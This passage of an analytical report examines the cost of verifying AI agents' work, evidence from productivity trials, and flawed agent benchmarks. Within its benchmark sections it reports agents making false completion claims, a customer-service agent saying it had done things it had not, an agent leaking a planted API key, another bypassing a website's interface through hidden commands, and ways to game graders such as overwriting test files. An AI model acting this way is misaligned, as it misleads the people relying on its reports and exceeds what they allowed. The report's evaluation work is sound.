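Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined people's judgements of images. In one study where only 10% of the images contained a target, larger groups missed more targets because the typical person missed them and the group's verdict reflected the typical judgement. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down, but neither worked. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback did help, but they also increased false alarms. A company could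 try something similar by planting known faults in agents' work, though reviewers would spend more time on false alarms.

### When checking is quick and reliable

People can miss failures that are easy to find. The pizza task had the fewest errors in the first Magentic-UI study, and anyone can check an order by looking in the cart. In the one failed attempt, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, but the cart contained only two.

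Running a program can reveal just as much. Before training, most wrong programs in the 2024 experiment failed the first test. In the CAD study by Rodrigues and colleagues, just opening the file would have exposed most of the false completion claims made without measurements.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies in which people engaged more with an AI system's output when it was easier to verify or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Explanations reduced overreliance only when they made verification easier or the consequences clearer.

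People may check what is easy and neglect the rest. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants often redid the arithmetic or compared screenshots with the text, but missed errors elsewhere. The aquarium sum can be correct even though one of the ticket prices is a guess. Adding up an expense claim shows only that its figures agree with one another. Comparing the total with a bank statement can also reveal a missing charge, because the statement doesn't depend on the agent's work.

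People can gain some of the same independence by working without seeing the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People who answered smaller subquestions without seeing the model's answers showed no such imbalance. But on the questions the model got right, they were 25.1 points less accurate than people who saw its answers.

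A check can also show that something is wrong without showing what to fix. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific research, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because many faults in the code could produce the same output.

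## When does checking cancel the time saved?

Delegating a task to an agent saves time only if checking the result, repairing it and dealing with missed errors take less time than doing the task by hand. At the completion rates on *OSWorld 2.0*, whether delegation saves time depends more on how easily a person can find the errors than on the agent's partial score. In most trials of people at work, AI saved time even after they checked its output. However, people can badly overestimate the saving, and some of the extra work can fall to whoever receives the result.

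### A simple cost model

Suppose a person hands a task to an agent and spends $V$ minutes checking the result. The agent completes the task with probability $s$, its strict completion rate. If the agent fails, the person notices with probability $d$ and spends $F$ minutes repairing the work. Otherwise they miss the failure, which later costs $L$ minutes, perhaps to sort out a rejected expense claim. The expected cost of delegating, in minutes, is

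$$V + (1-s)\,[\,dF + (1-d)L\,]$$

Delegation saves time if this is less than $T$, the time the person would need to do the task by hand. The partial score is not in the formula, so partial progress helps only by lowering the repair time $F$. It doesn't always lower $F$, because the person has to understand the agent's work before they can finish it.

Suppose $T$ = 96 minutes, about the median for a task on *OSWorld 2.0*, and $s$ = 0.206, the best agent's completion rate in June. Suppose also, with invented values, that a check takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of failures, that repairing a caught failure takes 50 minutes, and that a missed one wastes 300 minutes. The expected time is then 20 + 0.794 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300), or about 99 minutes, so doing the task by hand is slightly quicker. Skipping the check would raise the expected time to about 238 minutes.

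Now suppose the same agent does the same work, but its report lists exactly what it left unfinished. The check takes 10 minutes and catches every failure, so the expected time falls to about 50 minutes, although the agent's partial score and completion rate have not changed. The table shows the effects of a quicker check and a more reliable one separately.

| Case | Checking time | Failures caught | Expected cost |
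|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 min | 80% | 99 min |
| Quicker check only | 10 min | 80% | 89 min |
| More reliable check only | 20 min | 100% | 60 min |
| Agent reports exactly what is unfinished | 10 min | 100% | 50 min |

Most of the improvement comes from catching more failures, because a missed failure takes up 250 more minutes than a caught one. Extra partial progress helps less. If it cut the repair time from 50 minutes to 40, the expected time would fall only from 99 minutes to 93.

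The 50-minute figure holds only if the person can trust the agent's report. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest published claim precision on *Multi-step SWE*, failed about a quarter of the steps it reported as complete, so users still have to check the steps an agent says are finished.

A higher completion rate also helps. At the 41.7% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1, the original example would take about 78 minutes, saving 18. But this assumes that people still catch 80% of failures, which may be harder because newer agents' unfinished work is closer to complete. If people caught fewer than about 68%, delegating would again take more time than it saved. Reviewers in the third Magentic-UI study caught 54% of wrong answers, and at that rate the expected time would be about 116 minutes.

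The formula leaves out the time spent writing instructions, the agent's fee and the loss from rejecting good work, and these omissions make delegation look better than it is. It also leaves out the mistakes people make when they do the task by hand, which makes delegation look worse.

If a person checks everything an agent produces, the work takes at least as long as the checking, however good the agent is. *Counting the Bandages* applies this limit to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If they reviewed every result, even a perfect model that answered instantly would make the work only 3.7 times faster. OpenAI's announcement said roughly 100 times faster, but that counts only the model's time. With review included, the estimated speedup for GPT-5 is between 1.1 and 3.6 times, depending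 on how much work is needed to fix a failed result.

### How much checking is worthwhile?

A longer check usually catches more failures, so $V$ and $d$ are not independent. *Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo, connects them with a formula from the theory of search. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

$$d(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

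where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. Each extra minute of checking finds less than the one before, and a person should stop when another minute would cost more than it saves. In the notation used here, the best checking time is

$$V^* = \kappa \,\ln\frac{(1-s)(L-F)}{\kappa}$$

If the fraction is less than 1, checking isn't worth the time at all.

In the original example, a 20-minute check that catches 80% of failures implies a $\kappa$ of about 12.4 minutes. The formula then gives a best checking time of about 34 minutes, which would catch 94% of failures and reduce the expected time to 87 minutes. Delegation would save nine minutes, so part of the original loss came from checking too little.

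This result depends on the assumptions that a draft has at most one defect that matters and that a long enough search will find it. But some omissions can't be found just by searching longer. A reviewer who never thinks to scroll through the recipe website won't find the missing recipe, however long they spend reading the list.

The model also predicts that a better AI makes checked work faster but not more accurate. If a defect takes five minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that level, people who know the true error rate would check less as the AI improved, and about 0.85% of drafts would still have a missed defect. Making output easier to verify would reduce both the number of missed defects and the total time spent.

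People who trust the AI too much appear to save time, but they can lose more through the defects they miss. In the same example, someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 minutes less on each task when at least 8.5% of drafts are defective. The extra defects they miss turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

Lijo tested part of the model in 540 sessions with AI agents. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs on three companies, some of which contained one deliberately wrong figure. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine look-ups covered every figure. Its instructions counted each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

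Reviewers who were told to expect errors in 3% of drafts, when the true rate was 30%, spent 21 fewer minutes per draft on checking than reviewers who knew the true rate. But they missed errors in 22.5% of drafts, and each of those drafts lost 600 minutes, an average loss of 135 minutes across all drafts. Checking less was reasonable given what they had been told, because a 3% chance of losing 600 minutes is an average loss of 18 minutes, less than a full check takes. A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

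The 21 and 135 minutes are calculated from times assigned in the instructions, not measured from anyone's work. If a missed error had been counted as less than about 95 minutes instead of 600, trusting the false rate would have saved time overall. The study used only one reviewer model on one kind of document, with planted errors, and was too small to detect any but large effects. The reviewer nearly always looked up either every line or none, instead of adjusting its effort gradually as the model of checking predicts.

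The experiment also shows how much evidence is needed to justify skipping a check. Claude Haiku 5.5, the model that wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 drafts. If the drafts count as independent tests, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. A full check becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 4.5%, so the review could safely have been skipped. About 67 clean drafts would have been enough to show this. Agents that fail more than half of their long tasks are far above the 4.5% threshold.

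### When agents produce more than people can review

Checking each piece of work can be worthwhile even when checking all of it would take more time than anyone has. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University describe giving large groups of coding agents a research area and telling them to make progress. Over a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 possible papers and eight experimental programmes. Twenty-two of the papers were complete drafts.

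The researchers estimate that one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review these 53 items. This assumes three working days per item, which they consider short for a careful review of a full paper. They had reviewed only part of the material and found no major scientific error in that part.

By their account, a typical researcher in these fields publishes a few papers a year, usually with coauthors. Even seven months of review would therefore be worthwhile if the 45 papers were sound. But nobody yet knows how many are sound, new and useful, so the time saved is still only potential.

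A result that looks finished still needs review. In one episode, agents built a program to calculate lower bounds for optimisation problems and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the original bounds passed a corrected check, and a new run certified 203. The audit didn't show that any of the bounds was false, but it did show that some had not been proved.

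Automatic checks can do some of this work. The agents wrote some proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A person doesn't need to read such a proof line by line, but still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet done this for their agents' proofs.

### Trials that measured working time

The best-known evidence that AI can slow people down comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards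 believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

Checking accounts for only part of the slowdown. Screen recordings of some of the tasks showed developers spending about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes. Without that work, the task would still take about 108 minutes. These developers also knew their projects well, so they worked quickly without AI and had less time to save. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to unfamiliar code or new projects.

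The headline figure is also less precise than it looks. *Counting the Bandages* reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the average treats long tasks and variation between tasks. With a stricter method for small samples, the uncertainty range for the 19% figure just includes zero. Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the share of tasks on which AI saved time could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

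The models in that trial are now well out of date. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 and covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less, but the ranges for both estimates include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% reduction in time overall and a 12% reduction on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial benefit.

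METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably tended to be the ones where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much.

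Other trials have found clear savings. *Counting the Bandages* compares several of them, including those by Peng and colleagues, Noy and Zhang, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and Goh and colleagues. All of them tested AI systems much older than today's.

| Trial | Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | a self-contained programming task | 56% less | no significant difference |
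| Noy and Zhang | professional writing | 40% less | grades 18% higher |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | consulting tasks that suited the model | 25% less | quality scores at least 30% higher |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | a consulting task chosen to be hard for the model | 18–30% less | 14–25 points more wrong answers |
| Goh and colleagues | physicians reasoning about patients | about two minutes more per case | reasoning scores 6.5% higher |

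These times include any checking people did before handing in their work, but not the time others later spent dealing with errors. On the consulting task that was hard for the model, using AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer could be fixed in under about 48 minutes. Consultants without AI took about 38 minutes to do the whole task.

Studies of more recent work at AI companies suggest larger gains, but they measure output more directly than time. Epoch AI examined code from 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's agent program. AI judges estimated that on 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, the work would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

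Anthropic reports that its staff now merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Using that figure in a personal analysis, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025. If the code is worse, later repairs would use up some of the gain.

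### What people say about time saved and time spent checking

Surveys cover far more people than trials but rely on people's own estimates. The largest, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), from Northeastern University, surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers said they used AI at least monthly and that it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who reported saving at least eight hours accounted for more than half of all reported hours saved, so an average would be a poor guide to what a typical worker saves.

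People who use AI heavily report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work was were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, but this adds little value if the project didn't need the dashboard.

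Even the lower figures are open to doubt. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and they knew that developers in the earlier trial had misjudged their speed by about 40 percentage points. The sample came largely from professional networks and invitations, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

Few surveys measure how much of the time saved with AI is spent checking its output. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite one by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 US and UK scientists. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The other 54% spent a quarter or less, so most of these scientists kept at least three-quarters of the time they saved. Google and Google DeepMind belong to a company that sells AI, and the result excludes scientists for whom AI saved no time.

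Employers can also fill the saved time with more work. In October 2026, Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time US workers with computer-based jobs. *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 46% of those who used AI said their employers expected them to handle more work after they started using it. The extra work may leave people less time to check each task, though it doesn't cancel the time saved on each one.

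### When somebody else has to do the checking

In the cost model, the person who saves time by delegating also spends time checking. At work, one person may save time while a colleague checks and repairs the output. BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab use the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the real work. One example is a long report that lacks the context needed for a decision.

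BetterUp's main evidence is an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in September 2025. *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of them had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

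Workers might have spent most of those two hours on the work anyway. BetterUp researcher Alex Liebscher told AB magazine that the sender's use of AI added about 20 minutes to each incident. If the $186 covers the full two hours, only about a sixth of it, or $32, is an added cost.

All of these figures depend on recipients' memories and on their judgement that a colleague had used AI, and they miss any faulty work that recipients accepted as good. Senders' answers offer some support. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. The article attributes this to vague instructions to use AI and overloaded staff, and recommends training and more trust within teams. One of its authors is the chief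 executive of BetterUp, which sells services of this kind.

The news article *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) cites research on workslop and Karen Feigh's article on the burden of verification, and draws a much stronger conclusion, that AI is more trouble than it is worth. BetterUp's figures don't support this. If a sender saves an hour by using AI and the recipient loses an extra 20 minutes, together they are still 40 minutes ahead, provided the recipient finds every error.

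## Does passing every check mean the task is done?

In the cost model, work that passes every check needs no repair. In practice, project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests of a well-known benchmark. Agents can also pass every check while breaking a company's rules or leaking a password. Strict scores can also be too low, because one faulty check can fail a run in which the agent did everything right.

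### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from the original SWE-bench of Jimenez and colleagues. OpenAI selected them in 2024 with the help of software engineers, who screened out problems with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. As in the original, a problem counts as solved only if the model's code passes every test.

In March 2026, METR published a study of how many of these passes the people who maintain the software would accept. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

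Such decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these changes. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% received an adjusted rate of 50%. Merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores after this correction, compared with 34.9 points without it.

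The published figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Dividing by 0.68 to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency gives about 55%, so the maintainers would still reject a little under half.

The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI-written code as often as they rejected the human code. It also depends on 47 changes, and METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty from that small sample. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but reviewer noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

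Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, which would be failures by almost any standard. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which may not matter in a script that one person uses once. METR found a similar gap when it counted a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so fussiness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

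METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after feedback. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers had to work without their usual automated checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

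An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, examined what such code was missing and how long it would take to fix. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks, and none of the 15 changes was mergeable as delivered.

Four of the 15 changes passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each change that passed the tests, compared with an average of 42 minutes for all 15. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks.

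By these estimates, about a third of the work remained after a strict pass. The figure is rough because it comes from four changes and because METR's staff estimated the repair times without making the repairs. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

### What the final state leaves out

Most agent benchmarks grade only the final state of the files or records, so an agent can break rules along the way without losing credit.

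Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for broken rules in runs that τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, had counted as successes. Three models attempted each airline and retail task four times. An AI judge, GPT-5, then read the conversations and the company's policy. It checked whether the agent had:

- followed the policy
- described the policy correctly
- reported prices, dates and other data accurately
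- done what it said it had done
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions

The table shows each model's success rate before and after the researchers required a run to pass all six checks. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Agent | Tasks | Success rate on τ-bench | Success rate with all six checks | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
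| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, the extra checks reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral and lowered GPT-5's pass^4, its chance of succeeding in all four attempts, from 58% to 24%.

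Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something and then didn't. Advani searched for false completion claims only in failed conversations, so his counts would not include statements like these in runs that τ-bench marked as successful.

The researchers read all 131 of the airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94–95% of them. This shows that the judge raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The more serious limitation is that one violation of any kind disqualifies a run. Leaving a question unanswered counts as much as giving an unauthorised refund, so the last column doesn't show how many customers would have been harmed.

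A second study shows how much the choice of rules matters. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on tau2-bench. Across all of that model's runs, however, 449 of 723 recorded violations were for messaging the customer and using a tool in the same turn, which the instructions forbade but a customer would probably never notice.

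Some side effects are plainly harmful. *OSWorld 2.0* has eight checks for these, applies them to some of its tasks, and reports the results separately from the score. The checks detect problems such as leaked credentials, damaged documents, a nearly full disk and unsafe changes to access rights.

In one task, the agent has to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab, a website for sharing code. The developers had planted a fake API key (a kind of password for an online service) in one of the project's files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the file and saw the key, but treated it as an ordinary part of the program and uploaded it with the rest. The run passed every scored check and counted as a strict completion. If the key had been real, the user would have had to discover the leak and replace it.

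Another run with a perfect score is harder to judge. GPT-5.5 had to select a hotel suite and stop at the checkout page, but a moving pop-up got in its way. The agent searched the website's code for hidden commands and used one, under the user's login, to open the checkout page directly. The user ended up on the right page, but the method was acceptable only if the user and the website would have allowed it.

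GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs and extracted hidden data in about 14%. These figures include both finished and unfinished runs, so they can't be used to correct the benchmark's completion rates.

### Correct work that fails

Unfair tests make a strict score too low. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%, by February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

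The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, about a tool that draws diagrams of a program, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests can run.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that were not in the description. In one task, the description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed because of the other two.

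The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. So faults in the benchmark may account for a large part of the models' apparent remaining failures.

Models can pass unfair tests if they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required an `edit_only` option that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original solutions. Faulty tests can therefore favour a model that remembers the answer over one that works out a different but equally good solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench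 Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict and others too lenient. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was weak tests, which can pass an incomplete solution.

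The best models had already reached 80.3% on those tasks. If 200 of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. The engineers' count of broken tasks raises that minimum to about 105. Some of these passes may be genuine, since a task can be unfair and still be solvable, but the score doesn't show which.

OpenAI and METR measured different things, which helps explain why OpenAI's audits seem to conflict with METR's finding that the tests on SWE-bench Verified seldom reject good work. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, and concentrated on problems that a strong model often failed. METR looked at whether particular rejected solutions were good enough to merge, and a solution can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 rejected changes, covering 27 problems,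 and found valid work for only one problem. That sample is small, and one problem in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 19%.

### How small grading errors add up

Checks that wrongly reject correct work lower a strict score much more on long tasks. Suppose each check wrongly fails correct work with probability $e$, independently of the others. A perfect run of a task with $n$ checks passes them all with probability $(1-e)^n$, while its expected partial score is $1-e$.

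If a task has 27 checks, about the average for *OSWorld 2.0*, and each check has a 1% error rate, the probability that a perfect run passes them all is $0.99^{27}$, or about 0.76. About 24% of perfect runs would fail, though the average partial score would fall by only one point. The table shows the effect for other error rates and numbers of checks.

| Wrong rejections per check | Average partial score of perfect runs | Perfect runs that fail, 10 checks | 27 checks | 100 checks |
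|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 99% | 10% | 24% | 63% |
| 2% | 98% | 18% | 42% | 87% |

If the error rate were 1%, an agent that actually finished 27% of such tasks would have a published completion rate of 20.6%, which was the best result on *OSWorld 2.0* in June. This is only an illustration, because the benchmark's rate of wrong rejections may be higher or lower than 1%.

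Checks that wrongly accept faulty work affect a strict score less when runs contain several faults. If each check independently misses a fault 10% of the time, a run with one fault passes 10% of the time, but a run with three passes only 0.1% of the time. Most unfinished runs on *OSWorld 2.0* fail many checks, so an occasional missed fault would rarely make them count as complete. But if no check covers a requirement, as with the leaked key, every run that breaks it can pass.

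Grading errors are seldom independent in practice. A fault in a grading program usually fails every correct run of the same kind, so averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove the error. *OSWorld 2.0* has about 2,900 checks. If 1% of these checks, scattered at random, always rejected correct work, about 26 of the 108 tasks would be impossible to complete. If the faulty checks were all in five tasks, only those five would be impossible.

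Partial credit doesn't always help either. When the diagram tool's tests can't find `get_annotation`, the whole test file fails to load, so a correct solution would lose credit for every test in it.

*OSWorld 2.0* was checked before release for correct solutions that its graders marked down and for ways to earn credit without doing the work. The AI judge that grades some of its checks agreed with human graders on 98.5% of decisions across 20 tasks. If the judge graded three checks in a task and wrongly rejected correct work 1.5% of the time, it would fail a perfect run about 4% of the time.

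Some errors remained. On the visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained the right bank certificate but lost credit. The developers attribute this to a fault in how the grader standardised answers before comparing them.

The developers also labelled between 31% and 43% of each model's runs as possibly affected by a mismatch between the state the agent appeared to reach and the state the system recorded. The label covers expired logins, missing files and reset environments as well as grading faults, and a labelled run may have failed for other reasons too. These percentages therefore don't estimate the grading error rate, but they are high enough that not every failed run can be taken as proof of unfinished work.

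### Known faults and what has been fixed

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of tests for benchmarks. It mainly checks whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the relevant ability, and whether the grader correctly recognises a solution. They applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found problems of the first kind in seven and of the second kind in seven.

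Their simplest example is an agent that does nothing. In 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, the customer wants something the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35%.

The table shows this fault and several others that Zhu and colleagues measured.

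| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing | idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | an agent can overwrite the test files | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | scores about 31 points too high |
| *WebArena*, web tasks | the grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | scores 1.4–5.2 points too high |
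| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | the grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | scores about 33 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | the grader relies on outdated website layouts | scores 28 points too low |

The entries for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could gain from the fault, not how much published scores had been inflated. The OSWorld fault did lower a real agent's measured score, because changes to live websites had broken 13 of the benchmark's 46 Chrome tasks. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, an article on the blog of checklist co-author Daniel Kang, describes a grader that marked the agent's correct actions as wrong because it looked for a page element labelled "search-date" after the website had removed the label.

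Several of these faults have since been fixed. Zhu and colleagues corrected the CVE-Bench grader and closed a shortcut that had raised success rates on one type of attack by another 10 points. *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own copies of the websites its tasks depend on, so their layouts can't change unexpectedly.

Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a public leaderboard, lists known faults in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. Some had wrong answers in the grading key, and others rewarded agents for breaking the airline's policy. HAL now also reports results on the remaining 26 tasks alone. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has incorporated many user corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, dates the corrected release to 18 March 2026.

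Correcting the answer key doesn't solve the problem of the idle agent. If the right outcome is an unchanged database, checking the database can't distinguish an agent that read the policy and refused the request from one that did nothing. The grader would also have to check what the agent told the customer. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing simple baselines beside the main results, and an idle-agent baseline of 38% would have shown readers that GPT-4o's 35% meant little.

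## When is partial credit the better measure, and how should it be reported?

Partial credit is the better measure when agents almost never finish the tasks, because strict scoring then gives very different agents scores near zero. It is also better when a user can use the finished parts of a job without the rest. Much office work can't be used until it is all finished, so a partial score should be published with at least the completion rate and the share of the agent's completion claims that were true.

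### Comparing agents that rarely finish

Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 reached the pass mark of 0.95 on any task in the command-line benchmark of Li and colleagues, but partial credit separates them. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and scored at least 0.75 on five tasks, while Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10. Partial credit can't settle every tie, such as the one among models that passed exactly one task. Their averages ranged from 0.27 for GPT-5.4 to 0.32 for GLM 5.2, and with one run on each of 46 tasks, a difference that small could easily be chance.

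Partial scores can also show what kind of help an agent needs. In runs on this benchmark that stopped early without passing, Kimi K2.7 Code averaged a partial score of 0.51 and Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11. Better final checks might help some of Kimi K2.7 Code's runs pass, but Kimi K2.6 was stopping with most of the work undone. On *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of long command-line programming tasks, every agent passed fewer than 20% of the tasks, and step-by-step scores showed that most failures came in the early stages. Giving agents a human plan helped more than letting them correct their own errors.

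In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) propose the Graceful Degradation Score for long tasks. It is the same as the weighted partial score, with three to six subtasks per task. They argue that an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks in a two-hour job is meaningfully better than one that completes only one.

They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The table shows averages across the models. The unfinished-run score is calculated from the two columns before it.

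| Time a person needs | Graceful Degradation Score | Strict completion | Unfinished-run score |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 minutes | 0.81 | 76% | 21% |
| 5–30 minutes | 0.66 | 60% | 15% |
| 30–120 minutes | 0.61 | 51% | 20% |
| 120 minutes or more | 0.59 | 53% | 13% |

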